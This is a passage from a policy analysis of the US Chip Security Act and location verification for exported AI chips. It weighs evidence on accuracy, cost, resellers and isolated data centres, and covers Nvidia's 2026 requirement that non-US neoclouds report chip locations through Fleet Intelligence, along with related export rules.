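ITI's Mike Flynn made a different argument the same month in *The Unintended Consequence of the Chip Security Act*, published in DQIndia. Flynn accepted that companies had "valid commercial reasons" to verify locations, but objected to the government requiring it because foreign customers would think Washington was tightening its control over American AI technology. Flynn also complained that the latest version of the act raised the possibility of checking what chips were computing. The June amendment does not mention such checks.

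ITI's position is easier to defend than the SIA's, since companies would have no commercial reason to adopt a technology that did not work. But a check that works for a willing customer could still fail as a legal requirement if it is too inaccurate or too expensive, misses too many chips, or burdens data centres and resellers too heavily.

### Accuracy

The most thorough assessment came in September from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University. CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise explained the results to Tavenner (2026) in *Should We Track AI Chips?* The team compared physical inspections, inspections by post or video, inventory software and several ways of locating a chip from its signals on whether they were verifiable, accurate, secure and repeatable. Only physical inspections and delay-based checks met all four criteria, and the team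 recommended that BIS initially accept any method that did.

A location check needs to be more accurate the closer the chip is to a forbidden country. *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) reports tests on rented cloud GPUs in which timing narrowed the location of one chip to 79 km, in a region with more landmark servers, and that of another to 298 km. Either result would easily show that a chip in Singapore was not in China. For a chip in Hanoi, about 140 km from the Chinese border, only the 79 km result would be accurate enough.

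The American Security Fund and GeoComply, who support the bill, acknowledge that indirect cable routes, busy networks and equipment inside data centres all add delay. With a strict distance limit, the added delay would cause false alarms about lawful chips but would not hide smuggled ones.

The R Street Institute, a think tank that opposes the bill, points out in *The Export Control Cascade Part 2* (2026) that smugglers could put chips in places where the location estimate is ambiguous. This might work near a border but would be of little use to a buyer in Beijing or Shanghai, and more landmark servers would shrink the ambiguous areas.

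On this evidence, the check is accurate enough for many of the countries that matter. The SIA's criticism that it is "untested" is fairer, because nobody seems to have published false-alarm rates from a trial across many working data centres.

Hoefer had objected in 2025 that even a correct location could mean little. A GPU in Singapore might be running services for an American company, or an intermediary with ties to China might control it. This limits what the check can achieve but does not make it infeasible. Other rules can address who owns a chip. At the end of May 2026, for example, BIS announced that it was closing a potential loophole for sales to Chinese companies' subsidiaries in other countries, NBC News reported.

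### Cost per chip

The SIA gave no cost per chip, but published figures allow a rough estimate. At the top of Avellar and Grunewald's range, a chipmaker with a million chips abroad would spend $12.50 per chip each year on landmark servers, or about $64 per chip over five years including the firmware. By comparison, even Nvidia's much weaker RTX Pro 5500 lists for nearly $12,000.

The cost per chip would be higher for a smaller company, because the servers cost about the same however many chips they check. A company with 50,000 chips abroad would pay $250 a year per chip, unless several chipmakers shared a network. The number of servers is also uncertain. R Street cites CSET's range of 39 to 500, and a network near the top of that range might cost more than Avellar and Grunewald expected.

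CSET also simulated more than 10 million scenarios to estimate the cost of each method and how many diverted chips it would find. Inspections never found more diverted chips per dollar than delay-based checks. This is good evidence about which method to try first, but it does not show how much smuggling either would prevent. Feldgoise told Tavenner that the size of the deterrent effect was "unknowable".

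These figures make it hard to call the check itself costly, though they leave out the work of investigating false alarms.

### Chips already sold

A new rule could do little about most chips already abroad. Like the original bill, the amendment would not require owners to update chips that stayed where they were, and it would come too late for chips already smuggled into China.

Older chips could still join the system if their owners cooperated. According to R Street's account, CSET considered three places where a chip's reply could be signed:

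- Ordinary software is the cheapest option but the least secure.
- Dedicated hardware is the most secure, but chipmakers cannot add it to chips they have already sold.
- Firmware is a compromise, which CSET recommended.

Firmware would not work on every export-controlled chip either. It would rely on a protected area that keeps data and secret keys away from the rest of the system, which some of these chips lack.

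R Street also argues that using this protected area for location checks would open a new path into it and defeat its purpose. New code there would need careful review. But the chip can already sign messages that the server's main processor passes to it, so a location check would not necessarily need its own network connection. R Street warns that attackers could overload the landmark servers, but the likely result would be false alarms.

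*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* describes a possible alternative for chips that cannot sign a reply. The method combines timing with a physical fingerprint that identifies each chip, much as Tee and Happel did. It worked on a V100, a GPU that Nvidia introduced in 2017. But somebody has to record the fingerprint beforehand, so the method cannot find a chip that has already disappeared.

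The objection about existing chips is therefore mostly correct, but the rule would gradually matter more as data centres replaced their chips. The American Security Fund and GeoComply also expect smugglers to move on to newer models, which the rule would cover.

### Isolated data centres

Supporters such as the Center for AI Safety Action Fund say that data centres with no internet connection could be checked through on-site audits, which the bill allows. CSET's finding that physical inspections met all its criteria supports this argument.

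The weak point is that both versions of the bill refer to "periodic" audits. Rehman objects that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because otherwise a company can arrange what inspectors see. A news report cited by the American Security Fund and GeoComply gives some reason to worry about timing. According to the report, the Chinese AI company DeepSeek obtained Nvidia chips that had been installed in data centres in other countries. After the chips passed an inspection there, the installations were dismantled and the chips were shipped to China.

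Avellar and Grunewald suggest a check that needs no internet connection or site visit. BIS would pick serial numbers at random and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby US embassy or similar office. Data centres already know how to remove chips because they replace faulty ones. In one group of 1,056 Nvidia GPUs, operators replaced about 0.45 percent a year.

Avellar and Grunewald rate this method as highly effective, but CSET found that inspections by post were not secure enough. For example, embassy staff might receive a different chip with a copied label. Switching the chip on and checking its signature would make such a swap much harder. Sending chips away would still be awkward for military and other sensitive sites because data might remain on the equipment.

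Machines in the same data centre could also check on each other. Semiconductor Engineering's *Location Verification Becomes Much Bigger Concern For Chips* quotes a specialist who says a smuggler would then have to move the whole "neighborhood". This could work without outside servers, but it shows only that the machines are still together, so an auditor would first have to establish where the group was.

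Isolation therefore rules out one method, but verification is still possible. It becomes more expensive, because inspections need staff. The administration requested $450 million for BIS for the 2027 financial year, which Avellar and Grunewald think would still leave the bureau short of resources. They suggest that private auditors approved by BIS could do some of the work, though no approval system exists yet.

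### Resellers

The claim about the burden on resellers is the hardest to check, because there seems to be no published estimate of it. Feldgoise described each sale on a chip's way to its user as an opportunity for smuggling, but each sale would also require somebody to keep another record.

A delay-based check requires little from resellers, because the chip starts responding only after the final customer installs it. The registry of chips and their users would mean more work for resellers, because the June amendment would let Commerce require anyone involved in designing, selling, distributing or exporting a chip to provide information for the registry. The amendment leaves the question of who would have to report a failed check to public consultation.

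Avellar and Grunewald think it would be impractical to follow the paperwork for every chip through so many companies and countries. They suggest tracing a random sample of direct sales instead. Commerce could also ask each seller for only the serial numbers and the next buyer's name, which would be much less work. Foreign resellers already have to obey US export rules, so they should know who their buyers are anyway. But a small company in Malaysia might find American reporting rules burdensome, and BIS would struggle to check whether it had told the truth.

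### Support from companies that sell tracking

In June 2026 six companies that specialise in tracking shipments of sensitive technology wrote to congressional leaders in support of the bill. They included GeoComply, Multibeam and Fortaegis. According to NBC News, they called the requirements "technically feasible" and predicted "increased sales, faster export approvals, larger transactions" for chipmakers.

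The companies would probably benefit from the law, as NBC News noted. GeoComply already advertises chip-smuggling detection to exporters' compliance staff on a web page, *Location verification for export controls*, where they can book a demonstration. GeoComply's support is therefore weaker evidence than CSET's assessment, although the two largely agree about the technology.

GeoComply does have relevant experience checking customers' locations for companies such as Amazon Prime Video and the betting company FanDuel, whose customers may have reason to fake them. In their February paper, GeoComply and the American Security Fund also point out that the US Treasury recommends using location data to enforce financial sanctions. These examples show that location checks can be routine in regulated businesses. But a phone can use satellite signals, which are poorly suited to locating chips in a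 data centre, and a person trying to watch a foreign television programme will spend far less on cheating than a chip smuggler will.

Whether the prediction about sales comes true depends on the government, because neither the original bill nor the June amendment promises to loosen any export controls. The letter's signatories would gain customers as soon as tracking became compulsory, but chipmakers would gain them later, if at all.

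### What Nvidia and AMD lobbied against

In September, Nvidia and AMD lobbied the Trump administration to persuade lawmakers to remove or soften the defence bill's chip provisions. Mills (2026), in *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD*, relays a Politico report that the companies had stepped up contacts with the White House and senior Commerce officials.

One of those provisions, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would put into law limits on selling the most advanced AI chips to China and give Congress more control over export licences. Congress might then block chips that Commerce was willing to consider licensing, such as Nvidia's H200 and AMD's MI325X, which could directly reduce both companies' sales. The companies argued that broad restrictions would speed up China's efforts to build its own chips and that American companies would lose an important market.

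That is an argument against banning sales, not against tracking, since a location check would not prevent Nvidia from selling a chip to a licensed Chinese buyer. Mills also lists "proposed modifications to the Chip Security Act" among the companies' targets, but it is unclear which changes they opposed or whether they objected to location checks at all. The report of their lobbying is therefore good evidence that they opposed the sales limits but much weaker evidence that they opposed tracking.

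Mills does not say how much the campaign cost. American lobbying disclosures would not show it either, because companies report their total spending and the subjects they lobbied on, but not how much they spent on each bill.

AMD and Intel seem to have said almost nothing publicly about location tracking or kill switches. AMD belongs to the SIA, but a trade association's statement does not show how strongly each member agrees with it. The public case against these features comes from Nvidia and the trade bodies, and only Nvidia has set out a detailed position of its own on kill switches. Most of the published work on location checks concerns Nvidia's chips, so AMD and Intel might face different technical difficulties.

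### Foster's account

Nvidia was less clear about tracking than about kill switches. In October, *MIT Technology Review* asked the company whether Fleet Intelligence could help prevent smuggling. Nvidia did not answer directly but replied that governments and the media had found "insignificant diversion" of controlled products, "a drop in the bucket" compared with China's own computing power, according to Bot Mutiny's *Rep. Foster Says Nvidia Privately Told Him It Could Implement Chip Tracking* (2026). That claim is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's estimate that smuggled chips provided about a third of the AI computing power in China.

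On 12 November the magazine published an interview with Foster, who said Nvidia had been much more direct in private. He recalled that when he discussed the bill's technical safeguards with the company's representatives, their reaction was "yeah, of course we can do this". He added, "They never put anything in writing." Nvidia did not respond when the magazine asked it to comment or confirm his account.

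The story therefore depends on one legislator's memory of private conversations. Foster has designed chips, so he is less likely than most members of Congress to have misunderstood a technical answer. But he also sponsors the bill and has said since May 2025 that the technology was available.

His account is plausible because it fits Nvidia's earlier statements about feasibility and its release of Fleet Intelligence. *MIT Technology Review* thought the private remark went further than anything Nvidia had said publicly, presumably because it concerned the bill's requirements.

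Even if Foster remembers the words exactly, Nvidia's representatives might have meant that they could build a check for ordinary customers, without promising that it would catch a smuggler who tampered with the chip. They were also speaking only for Nvidia, while the SIA represents companies whose chips may lack the same security features. Still, the remark makes it harder to believe that Nvidia itself thought the bill was infeasible.

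Foster did not ask why Nvidia was not adopting such measures voluntarily. He said he planned a stricter bill for the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate. A chip would have to show that its licence was valid before it could connect, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). The bill would revive the part of his 2025 plan that the Chip Security Act had left out.

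## November and December 2026: Nvidia requires some foreign customers to report locations

On 30 November 2026, less than three weeks after Foster's interview, Nvidia announced that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to report their chips' locations through Fleet Intelligence, monitoring software it had offered as an option a year earlier. Nvidia set the terms of this requirement itself. On 3 December Huang told a Senate committee that he now believed smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia chips. Nvidia had not endorsed the Chip Security Act, which became part of a negotiated defence bill on 8 December, and had announced no change in its opposition to kill switches.

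### Who has to use the software

The requirement seems to have started in South-East Asia. Computing providers there had to register with Fleet Intelligence to become official Nvidia Cloud Partners, according to a Bloomberg report summarised on 6 November in Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. The US government was increasingly frustrated by smuggling through the region, and registration gave Nvidia another way to see where its chips were. A provider that refused would presumably just go without the official status, which is a weak penalty for a company that plans to send its servers to China.

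The rule announced on 30 November applies to neoclouds whether or not they want to be partners. Nvidia set it out in *NVIDIA Announces Expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance Programs* (2026), in a single sentence that defines neither "non-US" nor "Neocloud". Whether an American neocloud with a data centre in Malaysia counts as non-US depends on whether Nvidia looks at the company's headquarters or the location of the chips. A telephone company that rents out GPUs as a sideline could argue that it is not a neocloud.

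Nvidia gave no start date and did not say whether the rule covers chips that customers already own. It named no penalty for refusing. Since it cannot switch off a customer's chips, it can mainly apply pressure by withholding future ones. This should work well on a growing neocloud, whose business depends on getting the next generation of chips, but not on a shell company that plans to order once and disappear.

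Nvidia was much more open about the software's purpose than it had been in December 2025, when it presented Fleet Intelligence as a maintenance tool and foreign buyers could only suspect that American officials might see the data. It now advertised the software as a way for customers to "verify the identity and location of their products for BIS audits". This wording leaves it to the customer to present the evidence to BIS, although in normal use the software also sends its data to Nvidia.

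According to Nvidia, Fleet Intelligence "covers over 100,000 datacenter GPUs in the field". That figure includes the chips of users who installed the software voluntarily, so it does not show how many foreign neoclouds had complied. It is also small compared with the market, since Megaspeed alone had reportedly imported more chips.

### Which smuggling routes it would reach

The requirement works best for large cloud companies like Megaspeed. If Megaspeed's servers had been running Fleet Intelligence during the 2025 audit, Nvidia could have compared the serial numbers of the chips that were reporting with those of the chips it had sold, and sent people to look only for the rest. Nvidia would still have had to visit to check any chips that were in their boxes.

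Regular reports would also help detect whether customers were moving chips to China after an inspection elsewhere, as DeepSeek's suppliers allegedly did. If the software reported every day, Nvidia could see that thousands of chips had stopped reporting soon after the inspector left. It would still have to find out why, because a power failure or a move to another building looks much the same.

The rule does not cover other known routes. The Indian company that reportedly sent AI chips to Russia was a pharmaceutical business, and Earthmade Computer sold servers in California. Smugglers who know that Nvidia monitors neoclouds can order through another kind of company. To prevent this, Nvidia would have to extend the requirement to every buyer in a high-risk country, including universities and ordinary businesses.

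Resale is another gap. A neocloud may legally sell its old servers to a company that is not a neocloud, and the announcement does not extend the requirement to the new owner. Nvidia would notice that the machines had stopped reporting and could ask the seller who bought them, but after a second or third sale it might have nobody to ask. The agent can also run offline in isolated data centres, but Nvidia has not said whether a neocloud could meet the requirement that way. If it can, Nvidia would have to trust files that the customer had kept, at least on older chips that cannot sign them.

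Compulsory software also needs to be more secure, because a neocloud that has to install it might have a reason to falsify its reports, which customers who installed it voluntarily did not. H100s and H200s are a particular concern because their reports to Fleet Intelligence are unsigned. The trade associations' complaint that nobody had tested location checks against determined opponents now applies to Nvidia's own tool, and Nvidia has published no such test.

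Nvidia said it would also keep checking products at customers' sites after delivery. It will need to do this for chips that are switched off or that belong to anyone other than a neocloud.

### The new rule on remote access

Even a perfect location check would not reveal who is renting a chip. Chinese companies had been renting large numbers of Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, generally legally. In November 2026 BIS issued a rule meant to stop companies from getting around its restrictions through "remote computing arrangements involving data centers in third countries", as Martin reported. Under the rule, companies need a licence to export advanced chips to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. BIS said that these countries "present a higher-than-normal risk of diversion".

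The rule controls rentals partly by controlling hardware sales. BIS can block a sale to a data centre in Kuala Lumpur, for example, or use the licence application to ask who the tenants will be. Enforcement is harder once the chips are installed, because a tenant can be a subsidiary or a front for somebody else.

Nvidia announced that it would apply the rule worldwide and supported efforts in Congress to give the rule "statutory authorization", presumably because it thought existing law might not clearly cover remote access. It did not ask Congress to do the same for location checks, which remained the company's own requirement. On smuggling, it said only that it looked forward to working with Congress and the administration.

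The licence rule may also make customers more willing to accept tracking. Before the rule, Fleet Intelligence helped companies look after their machines but gave them no advantage with regulators. An exporter that needs a licence for Malaysia has a good reason to give BIS evidence of where its customers' chips are, though BIS does not seem to have promised faster approval in return.

Richard Rudometkin, whose company sells Nvidia servers in Malaysia, was ready to promise to use the software if it helped. He was much less happy about the licences. He told Martin that honest customers who had already passed background checks now faced "an entirely new layer of compliance", and he worried about "vilifying an entire region". Chipmakers had predicted that tracking would drive away buyers in markets including Malaysia, but Rudometkin complained about delay and suspicion rather than tracking. He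 is an American seller speaking for his customers, so his comments are only indirect evidence of what they think.

### Megaspeed and the Senate hearing

Nvidia tightened its rules while US authorities were investigating alleged smuggling by Megaspeed, which the company denies. According to Shepardson and Freifeld (2026), in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*, Huang himself came under scrutiny after reports that he had had an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. They write that US officials have accused the executive of links to Chinese intelligence, which China has denied.

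Huang resigned as chief executive in mid-November, reportedly forced out by the board, which reinstated him 11 days later. The new requirement came a week after his return and three days before he testified. The timing is unlikely to be a coincidence, but the pressure does not fully explain the requirement. Bloomberg had reported the South-East Asian condition before he resigned, and Nvidia had been developing the software since at least 2025.

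In his prepared testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (Huang, 2026), Huang said that Nvidia had deployed Fleet Intelligence "to help detect and prevent chip smuggling". The software can help detect smuggling of chips that run it, but the claim that it helps prevent smuggling is more doubtful, because it cannot stop a chip from working. It could prevent smuggling only by deterring potential smugglers who fear discovery, and many of them can avoid the software by buying through a company that does not have to install it.

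At the hearing, Huang said he believed that smugglers were moving computers containing Nvidia's chips, a more direct acknowledgment than he had made in writing. In May 2025 he had said that there was no evidence of any diversion, and as recently as October 2026 Nvidia had called the known diversion a "drop in the bucket". By the time of the hearing, prosecutors and journalists had been publishing evidence of the smuggling for more than a year. In his written statement, Huang explained that he "did not see clearly enough, until recently, NVIDIA's place in geopolitics".

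He wrote that he believed Nvidia "has not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting" them or would do so. He also wrote that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would continue to investigate. In these statements he denied that Nvidia knowingly supplied smugglers, but he did not address whether it should have asked more questions. That question could matter in an investigation because US rules forbid a seller to avoid learning about a planned diversion.

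Fleet Intelligence would make the same defence harder to use. If a neocloud's chips started reporting from the wrong country, or many of them stopped reporting, Nvidia would have a record of it. The company seems to have prepared for the extra work. It created a chief compliance officer role and a national security team, and its board set up a committee to oversee export controls. Nvidia's chief security officer, the position David Reber held when he attacked kill switches in 2025, will now report directly to Huang.

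Huang also told the senators that "no company alone can stop smuggling" and promised to share information with the government. He did not mention the Chip Security Act in his written statement. He was due to testify again on 10 December, in a closed hearing of the House Intelligence Committee.

### The Chip Security Act in the defence bill

Leaders of the armed services committees published the negotiated text of the annual defence bill on 8 December. The House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026) runs to more than 4,000 pages and covers subjects unrelated to AI chips, such as forest management. The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) described it as a product of the bill the committee approved on 16 June and the bill the House passed on 22 July. Both chambers still had to pass the negotiated text, and the president had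 to sign it. The House had not voted as of 8 December, but Shepardson and Freifeld reported that it could do so that week.

On the day of Huang's hearing, Tim Scott, the Republican chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, signalled support for the chip measures for the first time, according to a Politico report quoted in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). But Congress had little time left to pass them, because pending bills lapse when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027.

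Shepardson and Freifeld describe the tracking provision as "new requirements for businesses to track their chips to combat smuggling", but do not list the methods that would count. The version of the act that Newsroom America summarised in mid-November let companies comply through data centre inspections, their own statements, or signals from the chips. Only the last method would require the chip to do anything. If the negotiators kept all three, "track" overstates what the law would require, because the Commerce Department could accept paperwork and occasional visits for many products.

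Under Nvidia's own scheme, a neocloud that stops reporting has to answer to its supplier, but the act could involve the government. Huizenga's June amendment, filed with the House Rules Committee (2026), would have let Commerce require reports to BIS about failed checks, after giving companies "reasonable time" to verify or repair the mechanism. This would partly address the industry's worry about false alarms, since a data centre could fix a broken connection before anyone told BIS.

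It is less clear what happened to the clause on kill switches and geofencing, and the report by Shepardson and Freifeld mentions neither feature. The clause never prohibited Commerce from requiring a kill switch, so keeping or removing the clause would matter less to a chipmaker than whatever the bill says about stronger mechanisms later.

The bill combines tracking with restrictions that Nvidia has much more reason to oppose. Chris McGuire, who worked on the National Security Council under President Biden, told Reuters that it would ban exports of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for 18 months and make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. Congress would also gain power over exports of advanced chips. A company might therefore lobby against the bill even if it had no strong objection to location checks, and a legislator might vote for it without thinking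 much about them. The Blackwell ban would also preserve the incentive to smuggle those chips, making location checks more useful.

### Foster's plan for operating licences

Foster plans a stricter bill for the new year that would require advanced GPUs to have a licence to operate, but he has not published its text.

It is unclear what a chip without a valid licence would be unable to "connect" to. If it could not connect to other chips, it would be of little use for training the largest models, which takes thousands of chips working together, but it might still do smaller jobs by itself. If it needed a licence only to reach the internet, the requirement would be a much weaker obstacle to a smuggler, who could run the chip in an isolated data centre. Petrie's design avoids the problem by stopping the chip's computing altogether when an allowance runs out.

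Another open question is who would sign the licences. If the Commerce Department did, a foreign data centre's machines would depend on an American government office for as long as it used them, and chipmakers say their customers will not accept that. If Nvidia did, it would be able to disable the chips, a power it has repeatedly said should not exist.

Foster's bill would also take effect slowly. Researchers estimated that the hardware version of licensing would take 18 months to four years to develop, so even if Congress passed such a law early in 2027, the first chips might not appear until between mid-2028 and 2031. A firmware version could come sooner but would be easier to defeat.

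The industry has suspected from the start that tracking is a first step towards control, and the plan supports that suspicion. Foster co-led the House version of the tracking bill, and he was describing a successor before Congress had passed that bill. But he had openly proposed both measures together in 2025, and Congress chose to go ahead with only one. A legislator who voted for location checks could still reject licences.

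### What Nvidia has conceded

| Question | Nvidia's position in 2025 | Its position by 8 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Are smugglers diverting its chips? | Huang saw "no evidence" in May | Huang believes they are |
| Can it locate chips after sale? | Reportedly no in May; by December it had software that could | Yes, if they run Fleet Intelligence |
| May a customer refuse to report? | Yes | Not if it is a neocloud outside the United States |
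| Should the law require location checks? | It took no public position, but its trade associations opposed the bill | It has not endorsed the bill, but says it will work with Congress |
| Should chips have kill switches? | No | It has announced no change |

The change in the third row is the largest. Fleet Intelligence fitted Reber's exception for optional software when customers were free to decline it. A neocloud that may lose its supply of chips if it removes the software has little choice. It still technically controls the software, because it installs the agent and can turn it off, and Nvidia cannot use the agent to command the chip.

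ITI had accepted location checks that companies choose for commercial reasons and objected only to a government mandate. Nvidia's requirement is formally a commercial decision, but customers may not see it that way, because Nvidia describes the software as a tool for audits by an American agency and introduced the requirement under pressure from Congress. If buyers in Singapore or the Gulf mind being tracked, they have little reason to care whether the requirement came from Nvidia or Washington. Their orders over the next year should provide the first real evidence, outside China, of how much location tracking costs a chipmaker.

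Making its own rule benefits Nvidia because it can decide whom to cover, how strictly to enforce the rule and when to end it. If the issue drew less attention, Nvidia could drop the requirement for neoclouds almost as quietly as it reportedly dropped its limit on cryptocurrency mining. That gives the sponsors of the Chip Security Act a good reason to want a law even if Nvidia keeps all its promises.

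Nvidia has conceded nothing on kill switches. In August 2025 it said that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors", as quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia opposes potential kill switch feature in exported chips* (2025), and neither the November announcement nor Huang's written statement mentions them. Requiring customers to report locations does not commit Nvidia to adding kill switches. If a neocloud stops reporting, Nvidia can send an inspector, tell BIS and refuse the next order, but the chips the neocloud already has will keep working.
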